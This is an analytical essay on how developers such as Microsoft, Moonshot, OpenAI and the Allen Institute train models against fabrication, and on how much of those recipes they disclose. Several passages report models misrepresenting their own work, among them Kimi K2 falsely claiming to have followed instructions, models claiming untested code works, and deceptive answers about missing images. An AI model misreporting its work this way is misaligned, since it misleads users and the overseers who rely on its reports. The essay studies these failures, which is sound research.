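Microsoft tested the result on SimpleQA, which consists mostly of obscure facts. Small models such as Phi-4 can answer only 5% to 10% of the questions. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of those attempted. If C is the share of questions answered correctly and A the share attempted, this simplifies to

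F1 = 2C / (1 + A)

| Version of Phi-4 | SimpleQA F1 |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.7 |
| SFT and pivotal-token DPO | 2.9 |
| SFT and whole-response DPO | 2.9 |
| SFT and both rounds (the released model) | 3.0 |

The base model scored higher than all of these, and higher than Qwen 2.5 14B, a rival of the same size, which scored 5.4. Post-training seems to have made Phi-4 worse on this benchmark.

Abdin and colleagues argue that it made the model better. They compare two hypothetical models. One always guesses, and gets 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong. The other gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines the rest. The cautious model gives up only three right answers per hundred questions and avoids 91 wrong ones. Yet its F1 is slightly lower than the guesser's, at 5.7% by the formula compared with 6%.

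This happens because attempting one more question raises F1 whenever the chance of being right is greater than C / (1 + A), which is half the current score. A model with an F1 of 6% gains from any guess with more than a 3% chance of being right, while a model with an F1 of 80% needs more than a 40% chance. F1 therefore discourages guessing in strong models but barely does so in weak ones. If each wrong answer instead carried a fixed penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, the cautious model would score higher once the penalty exceeded about a thirtieth of the credit for a right answer.

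I think the argument is right about the metric, but a falling F1 alone doesn't show that Phi-4 benefited, because it could equally mean that the model forgot facts and kept guessing. Microsoft provides the additional evidence in a chart showing that Phi-4 left more and more SimpleQA questions unattempted during post-training.

The scores also give a rough idea of how many right answers the model lost in post-training. The released model's F1 was 3.0, so it got between 1.5% and 3% of the questions right, depending on how many it attempted. The base model scored above 5.4. If it attempted nearly everything, it got more than 5% right, and post-training lost at least two right answers per hundred questions, some of which would have been lucky guesses. That is a small loss for a model this weak on obscure facts, given that it now avoids most of its wrong answers.

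### What the training didn't fix

Every version in the table of SimpleQA scores was trained on some abstention or safety data, so comparing them can't isolate that data's effect. Microsoft would have needed a model that went through the same training rounds without it. General fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts, which would lower the share of right answers even without abstention or safety data.

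The larger gap in the Phi-4 report is that it doesn't give a figure for how often the model declines questions it could answer. SimpleQA can't fill this gap, because it is so hard for Phi-4 that declining almost every question looks sensible. Results on DROP, a test that asks about a supplied passage, give some cause for concern. Phi-4 scored 82.8 after SFT, 86.1 after pivotal-token DPO and 75.5 after both rounds of DPO. Phi-4's developers call the standard DROP score reductive and believe it understates the model's ability. The lower final score may come from formatting, but An and colleagues found that abstention training on trivia can make a model decline questions whose answers are in the supplied text. Counting the abstentions on DROP would have shown whether they lowered the score.

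Phi-4 also still sometimes answers "Who is X?" with a made-up biography when X is merely a plausible name, a weakness that Abdin and colleagues acknowledge. This behaviour is close to what the training covered, because the impossible trivia questions included invented people. Abdin and colleagues describe the data as a remedy for "simple settings" and expect a search engine to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

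Phi-4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on closed-domain hallucination. In conversations that GPT-4o simulated and graded, it scored 4.62 out of 5 for keeping to information in the prompt, compared with 4.79 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. None of the abstention data dealt with supplied texts.

Some of Phi-4's tendency to fabricate may come from pre-training. Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text, and found that models trained only on such text hallucinated more. A 13-billion-parameter test model trained this way scored 14.8 points lower than Phi-3 on TriviaQA, though it did better on mathematics and code. Including rewritten web pages narrowed the gap to 7.7 points. Microsoft then gave web pages and rewritten web pages 15% each of the final mixture, partly to protect the model's knowledge. A developer who copied only the abstention data would be applying it to a model with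 different gaps in its knowledge.

### Kimi K2's faithfulness judge

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, addressed closed-domain hallucination in Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot trained a judge model to find sentences that make a factual claim without supporting evidence in the context, and used that judge as a reward model in reinforcement learning.

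Given the notice about Northgate Library, the judge would accept "Return your books to the Mill Street branch" and flag "The branch is open until 8 pm". Judging each sentence gives more precise feedback than one verdict on the whole email, but less precise feedback than FActScore, which checks each claim separately.

Moonshot wanted this for agents, which search, run programs and call other tools over many steps. The context then includes everything the tools have returned. If a search for Kalai's dissertation returns an error and the model supplies a title anyway, the judge should flag the title because nothing in the context supports it. OpenAI's training on broken tools, announced the following month, targeted the same behaviour by rewarding the model for admitting failure. Moonshot's judge penalises the unsupported claim, but Moonshot doesn't say in the report whether admitting failure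 earns any extra reward.

This method is harder to apply to questions answered from memory. When a user asks for the dissertation title without supplying a source, no sentence in the context supports any answer, so a judge that checked only the context would flag the true title along with the false ones. Moonshot presumably used the judge only on tasks that come with source material, though it doesn't say so.

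The three-sentence description of the judge leaves out who labelled its training data, how often it is wrong and how its verdicts on sentences are combined into one reward for an answer. The method of combining them affects behaviour a good deal, since some methods encourage padding and others encourage brevity. Moonshot did limit padding in general by setting a maximum length for each type of task and penalising longer answers.

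For tasks with complicated instructions, Moonshot also added a "hack-check layer" to detect when K2 falsely claims to have followed an instruction. The faithfulness judge could miss this kind of fabrication, since a claim such as "I kept the summary under 100 words" is about the answer itself.

### A second reward that discourages doubt

For open-ended requests, Moonshot had K2 compare pairs of its own answers against written rubrics and used the results as a reward. Moonshot lists factuality among the qualities this was meant to improve, but none of the three core rubrics in the report covers accuracy. They cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone free of flattery. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request, and some of those may have covered accuracy.

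Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics can make K2 overstate its certainty because they prohibit disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward direct, decisive answers. The two prohibitions printed in the report are against opening with praise and against explaining why the response is good, while the ban on hedging appears only in the discussion of limitations.

Consider three answers to the dissertation question, when the model has an invented title in mind:

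- "It is called X" is direct, and the rubrics favour it.
- "I think it is called X, but I might be wrong" is more honest, but loses credit for the disclaimer.
- "I don't know" contains no disclaimer about an answer, but also gives no answer to a question that expects one.

If the critic can't identify the true title, it will probably prefer the first answer. InstructGPT's labellers had the same problem, but here the rules explicitly favour confidence. Moonshot wrote them that way because models can add disclaimers to every answer to score well with a judge, which makes the disclaimers uninformative. A rubric could instead reward hedging only where the model is often wrong, but that would require measuring the model's knowledge.

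Moonshot kept updating the critic during training, using K2's answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. It classes the faithfulness judge as a verifiable reward, even though the judge is a model and can make mistakes. So the critic may have learned something about unsupported claims from the judge. That would help when K2 works from a supplied text, but do little when it answers from memory.

### K2's scores with and without a source

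K2's results fit this division. Unlike SimpleQA, the three faithfulness tests in the table give the model a source to work from. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Model | FACTS Grounding | HHEM | FaithJudge | SimpleQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 92.6 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 68.3 | 88.9 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.5 | 94.5 | 75.7 | 13.2 |
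| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.6 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 23.3 |

K2 scored 20 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on FACTS Grounding but only about three points higher on SimpleQA. Moonshot modelled its judge on the FACTS Grounding evaluation, so K2's high score there could partly reflect training for that style of test. K2 also came first on one of the other two faithfulness tests and second on the other. Those tests use different graders, so it is less likely that K2's results come only from training for one kind of judge.

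The comparison is between finished models, and K2 also had different pre-training data from the other models. The evaluation section of the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't include a version of K2 trained without the judge.

K2's base model answered 35.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly when shown five solved examples, and the post-trained model answered 31.0% correctly. Phi-4 had a similar drop while abstaining more often. Moonshot reports only the share of correct answers, so K2 may have declined more questions or made more mistakes. Moonshot's rubrics make increased abstention a less likely explanation for K2 than for Phi-4.

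### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

Moonshot's next generation of models, released in 2026, changed how the rewards reach the final model. *Kimi K3*, an unofficial set of research notes, outlines three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning of nine specialist models, and distillation of the nine into one student model. The specialists differ in field and reasoning effort.

Any of the nine specialists could be trained with a reward for faithfulness, and the effect on the student would depend on which prompts that specialist guides. Suppose one specialist handled conversation and another handled coding, and only the first was trained against a faithfulness judge. The student could then learn to report sources carefully in conversation but also learn from the coding specialist to claim that untested code works.

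This kind of distillation has an advantage over copying answers from a larger model. The specialists all come from the same fine-tuned model, so they and the student probably contain much the same factual knowledge. When the student learns a confident answer from a specialist, it is more likely to have the knowledge behind that answer than Phi-4 was when it learned from GPT-4o.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, compares two ways of giving its newest model access to search after training (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In retrieval-augmented search, the system fetches results and the model answers from them. In agentic search, the model decides what to look up and can search again. On 196 easy factual questions, agentic search gave the better answer 110 times and retrieval-augmented search 43 times, with 43 ties.

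That is a sizeable difference from a change that involves no training against fabrication. It also makes before-and-after comparisons of two models harder to interpret, since a newer model may be more accurate only because it searches more. The difference is in how often each method's answer was better overall, so it doesn't show how many false claims either method produced.

### Developers that release the data

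The Allen Institute for AI publishes the post-training data for Tülu 3 and its OLMo models. Anyone can search that data for answers that admit ignorance, read them, and count how many are about missing knowledge and how many decline a harmful request. Readers of Microsoft's report can't separate Phi-4's abstention pairs from its safety pairs.

The base models are public too, so an outsider could run a more useful test. They could take factual questions from the SFT data, sample the base model's answer to each one several times, as Microsoft did, and count how many of the training answers state facts the model didn't know. For Llama 3 or Phi-4, only the developer can do this with the actual training set.

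Counting "factuality examples" would still miss much of the data that can affect fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues' evidence suggests that training a model on a correct answer about an obscure person can encourage fabrication if the model hadn't already learned the fact, and nobody would label that example as factuality or abstention. The dataset also doesn't record why its creators included a given example, or what they tried and rejected.

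A model with public training data may still answer confidently without signalling that it doesn't know. Anthropic's researchers used Olmo 3 7B when they needed a small model that does this. Because the data are public, others can look for the examples that taught it to answer that way, remove them and retrain it.

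## How much of each recipe can an outsider reconstruct?

The Allen Institute releases its training data, so outsiders can rerun its training. For other developers' models, outsiders have only written descriptions. This table applies the six-part checklist to nine models. "Stated" means an outsider could repeat that part of the factuality training from what the developer has published. "Partly" means something important is missing.

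| Model | Target behaviour | Source of prompts | Labelling | Quantities and thresholds | Stage and mixture | Ablation or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Stated |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
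| Llama 3 (2024) | Stated | Partly | Stated | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Claude (2026) | Stated | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Phi-4 (2024) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated |

OpenAI and Google have released newer models than the ones in the table, but Astra's system card and the Gemini 2.5 report are their most detailed recent accounts of training. The Claude row combines Anthropic's constitution with its recent system cards.

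Some of these marks are debatable. GPT-4 gets "partly" for quantities because of a single number, the limit of five repeats in its self-checking loop. OpenAI and Microsoft published scores from before and after certain training stages, but GPT-4 and Phi-4 still get "absent" for ablations because those stages also included other kinds of data. Gemini 1.0 gets "partly" for target behaviour because Google didn't say what the model should do when it doesn't know an answer. Claude gets "partly" for labelling because Anthropic says it uses the constitution to grade training data, but doesn't say how the grader recognises a false claim.

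OLMo 3 is the hardest to assess because the Allen Institute doesn't present a separate factuality recipe. An outsider would have to decide which examples count as factuality training and infer their purpose. But someone who only wanted to reproduce the model's behaviour could skip this and train on the whole dataset.

### What developers disclose most and least

Developers at least partly describe the target behaviour for all nine models in the table. They give only some of the quantities and thresholds for three models, and none for the other six. Only Google, for Gemini 1.0, and the Allen Institute provide an ablation or the data.

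A target behaviour is easy to publish and tells customers what to expect. Thresholds mostly interest people who want to copy or check the training, and without them, those people can get very different results. For example, different reasonable readings of "consistently" in the description of Llama 3's probe produce very different numbers of abstentions.

OpenAI and Google have each become less specific since 2023. OpenAI disclosed something about five of the six items for GPT-4, but only the target behaviour for Astra. In 2025, though, it explained how it used impossible tasks to train GPT-5 to admit failure. OpenAI's general description of training data has become formulaic. In the GPT-5.6 card, it opens with almost the same sentence about "diverse datasets" that OpenAI used for o3 a year earlier.

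Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported, less than a year after promising at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. When Google later published a six-page card, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and warned of a "race to the bottom". A Google spokesperson told Fortune it was inaccurate to suggest the company had gone back on its commitments. Google then published the fuller technical report. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025).

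Test results can also be missing. Mashable reported in 2026 that Google didn't publish hallucination rates for its latest models, although the company said more safety results would follow.

An outsider can now learn more than in 2023 about how to train a model against fabrication, but less about how OpenAI and Google train their leading models. Phi-4's recipe, from December 2024, is more complete than any of the 2023 ones, and OLMo 3 came out a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the behaviour they want in much more detail than they did in 2023.

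### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also found a decline. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build, release and monitor their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

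Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators, and they compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that hadn't submitted a report. The indicators for training stages and objectives are better evidence because they stayed largely the same. Only about half of the companies now disclose this information, a smaller share than before, though the set of companies also changed.

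The researchers published each company's answers with the reasons for its scores. The next table gives the indicators most relevant to post-training, taken from Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*. For each indicator, a company gets 1 point for adequate disclosure and 0 otherwise.

| Indicator | Google, Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human-generated data | 0 | 0 |
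| Instructions to the people who produced it | 0 | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 | 0 |
| Purpose of the synthetic data | 1 | 0 |
| Training stages | 1 | 0 |
| Objective of each stage | 1 | 0 |
| Enough detail to replicate the data | 0 | 0 |

Google's four points would barely help anyone rebuild its factuality training. Its answer about the purpose of synthetic data deals with prompts that provoke harmful responses. Its three training stages are filtered pre-training, SFT and RLHF, which most developers use in some form. A company can score well on general questions about training while disclosing almost nothing about how it reduces fabrication.

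The Index also covers "mitigations", the steps companies take during post-training to reduce risks. Eight companies list theirs, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of whether they work, and no company publishes enough for others to reproduce those tests. Anthropic scored somewhat better than OpenAI overall. It disclosed adequate information on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on several more.

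Microsoft and the Allen Institute, which have the two most complete rows in the checklist table, don't appear in the Index. Microsoft declined to take part, and the Index excludes non-profit developers. The Index is therefore a good guide to how open the largest companies are, but it understates how much an outsider can learn from the field as a whole.

### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell regulators much more than they tell the public. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. A developer must publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. The template covers both pre-training and post-training, but it groups data into broad types, such as public datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data. A developer could complete it by naming the models that generated its synthetic data,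 without mentioning that it used some of that data to train its model to abstain.

The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The documentation covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. The developer gives a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model.

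The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, includes a form for this documentation. The form marks whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to publish any of it. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

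For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a report on severe risks and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks. The code specifies four such risks, which do not include everyday fabrication: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A regulator could use these powers to learn about the target behaviour, the source of prompts, and the training stages. It would be less likely to learn whether the training worked, because the documentation rules don't require developers to compare models trained with and without each ingredient. The Act also exempts many free and open-source models from the technical documentation requirement, so the Allen Institute may have to give regulators less information than OpenAI does, even though it publishes far more.

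### What a reported gain can prove

A developer that won't publish its recipe can still publish evidence that the recipe works. Comparing the same model with and without factuality training isolates the effect of that training, whereas comparing model generations also captures the effects of size, pre-training data, tools and any other changes.

| Models compared | Result | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
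| Gemini Pro without and with factuality training | Inaccurate responses fell from 6.7% to 3.8% | With and without |
| The same two models | Attribution rose from 40.2% to 60.0% | With and without |
| The same two models | Accuracy on prompts that need hedging rose from 0% to 69.3% | With and without |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Open-domain score rose 19 points and closed-domain score 29 | Across generations |
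| Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus | Nearly twice as many obscure questions right | Across generations |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 (27B) | FACTS Grounding rose from 62.4 to 74.9 | Across generations |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA rose from 24.9% to 54.0% | Across generations |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking | Deceptive answers about missing images fell from 87% to 9% | Across generations |
| Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 | Calibration error fell from 50.3 to 23.4 points | Across generations |
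| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Misrepresented coding work fell to a quarter of the earlier rate | Across generations |

All three with-and-without results come from one pair of Gemini models that Google first reported on in 2023. Independent researchers have run many such comparisons on open models, but developers have published very few for the models they release.

Suppose GPT-3.5 scored 48% on OpenAI's open-domain test and GPT-4 scored 67%. If GPT-4 would have scored 64% without its hallucination training, that training accounts for 3 of the 19 points, but if it would have scored 50%, the training accounts for 17. A developer deciding whether to copy the method would want to know which is true, but the published gain is the same in both cases.

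A few results, such as GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA and Kimi K2's drop on SimpleQA, fall between the two types because they compare one model before and after all of its post-training. This comparison rules out pre-training as the cause of the change but doesn't isolate the effect of the factuality data.

The choice of baseline can also make a gain hard to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and reported an improvement in accuracy. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI compared the update with the older GPT-5.5 Instant instead of the previous version of Sol, and didn't publish the prompts, the sample size or the grading procedure. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's better use of retrieved sources. That would help people who use the model with search, but it wouldn't show that the model fabricates less from memory.

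Even a with-and-without comparison has limits. Google's confidence intervals probably reflect how many responses annotators checked, not how much the result would vary if Google trained both models again. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel dealt with this by training 800 models, which would be far too expensive for a flagship model. Google also reported results for only one size of Gemini, so its other models may have gained more or less.

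The test should also be independent of the training. If it closely resembles the training tasks, a large gain may show only that the model learned those tasks. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI updated it to identify the alignment tests it had built after training. The company also cautioned that finding no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting.

### The case for withholding details

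Competition is the reason developers give most plainly for withholding details. OpenAI cited it in the GPT-4 report, and Google told the Index's researchers that disclosing a model's cost could expose its research investments and product plans to competitors. The argument is fairly strong for thresholds and mixtures. A developer may need dozens of training runs to find a cut-off that reduces fabrication without making the model decline too often, but a rival could copy the published number in an afternoon. If every such finding became public, companies would have less reason to pay for the training runs.

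IBM is a partial counterexample. It scored 95 out of 100 on the Index and even estimated that post-training accounted for $2 million of the $10 million it spent on its Granite 3 8B model. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends largely on a company's own choices. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are building on, and Granite is a small model, so IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a company that competes mostly on having the best model.

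Developers also face legal risks over their data. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on, and they mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in one such case. Every question in Llama 3's knowledge probe came from a passage of pre-training text, so releasing the full dataset would show what Meta had trained on and might republish copyrighted passages. Releasing flagged ChatGPT conversations could expose users' personal information.

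Google also argues that detailed reports about training data would help attackers manipulate its models. Suppose a company disclosed that it labels an answer as an error in its training data once 50 users flag it. A campaign group could then organise 50 people to flag a true statement about a politician. Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't prevent this attack but would make it harder to plan.

The same concern applies to graders. If a developer publishes the prompts for its factuality judge, competitors can train models to score well on that judge, and the prompts may end up in the developer's own future training data. The judge's scores would then become less informative, as has already happened with public benchmarks.

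### The case for publishing them

The strongest reason to publish a recipe is that a plausible method can fail in ways its developer didn't notice or measure. Researchers who trained open models and tested them on new tasks found that abstention training can make models decline questions even when a supplied document contains the answer. Nobody outside Meta can run the same test on Llama 3's abstention data, and Meta didn't report whether it did so. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that access to training data is essential for reproducible research and for interpreting test results.

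Publication also lets others check a company's claims. Bankston's complaint was about safety evaluations, but it applies to factuality too. A company that chooses the questions, the grader and the baseline can produce a flattering number in many ways, even without intending to. If outsiders could rerun the test, the company would have more reason to choose all three carefully.

Sharing methods could also reduce fabrication in models from developers that can't afford to discover those methods themselves. A hospital that uses a small open model could benefit from the best way to teach abstention, whichever company found it. On this view, factuality training is more like a safety feature than a competitive advantage. Microsoft published its prompts for Phi-4, which shows that a large company can share much of such a recipe. OpenAI also acknowledged the scientific benefits of publication in the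 GPT-4 report, where it said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those benefits against competition and safety.

Developers have much better reasons to keep some parts of a recipe secret than others. Disclosing training data can expose a company to lawsuits, and disclosing a detailed mixture can help its rivals. Publishing a judge model's error rate, or the number of answerable questions a model declines after training, does neither. Google published results for Gemini 1.0 with and without its training against fabrication, but did not release any of the training examples.

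If a company can't release its data, an outside auditor could check a random sample of a few hundred labels under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the share that were wrong. That number would reveal very little to competitors, but it would show whether the model had learned to avoid fabrications or had learned some of its judge's mistakes.
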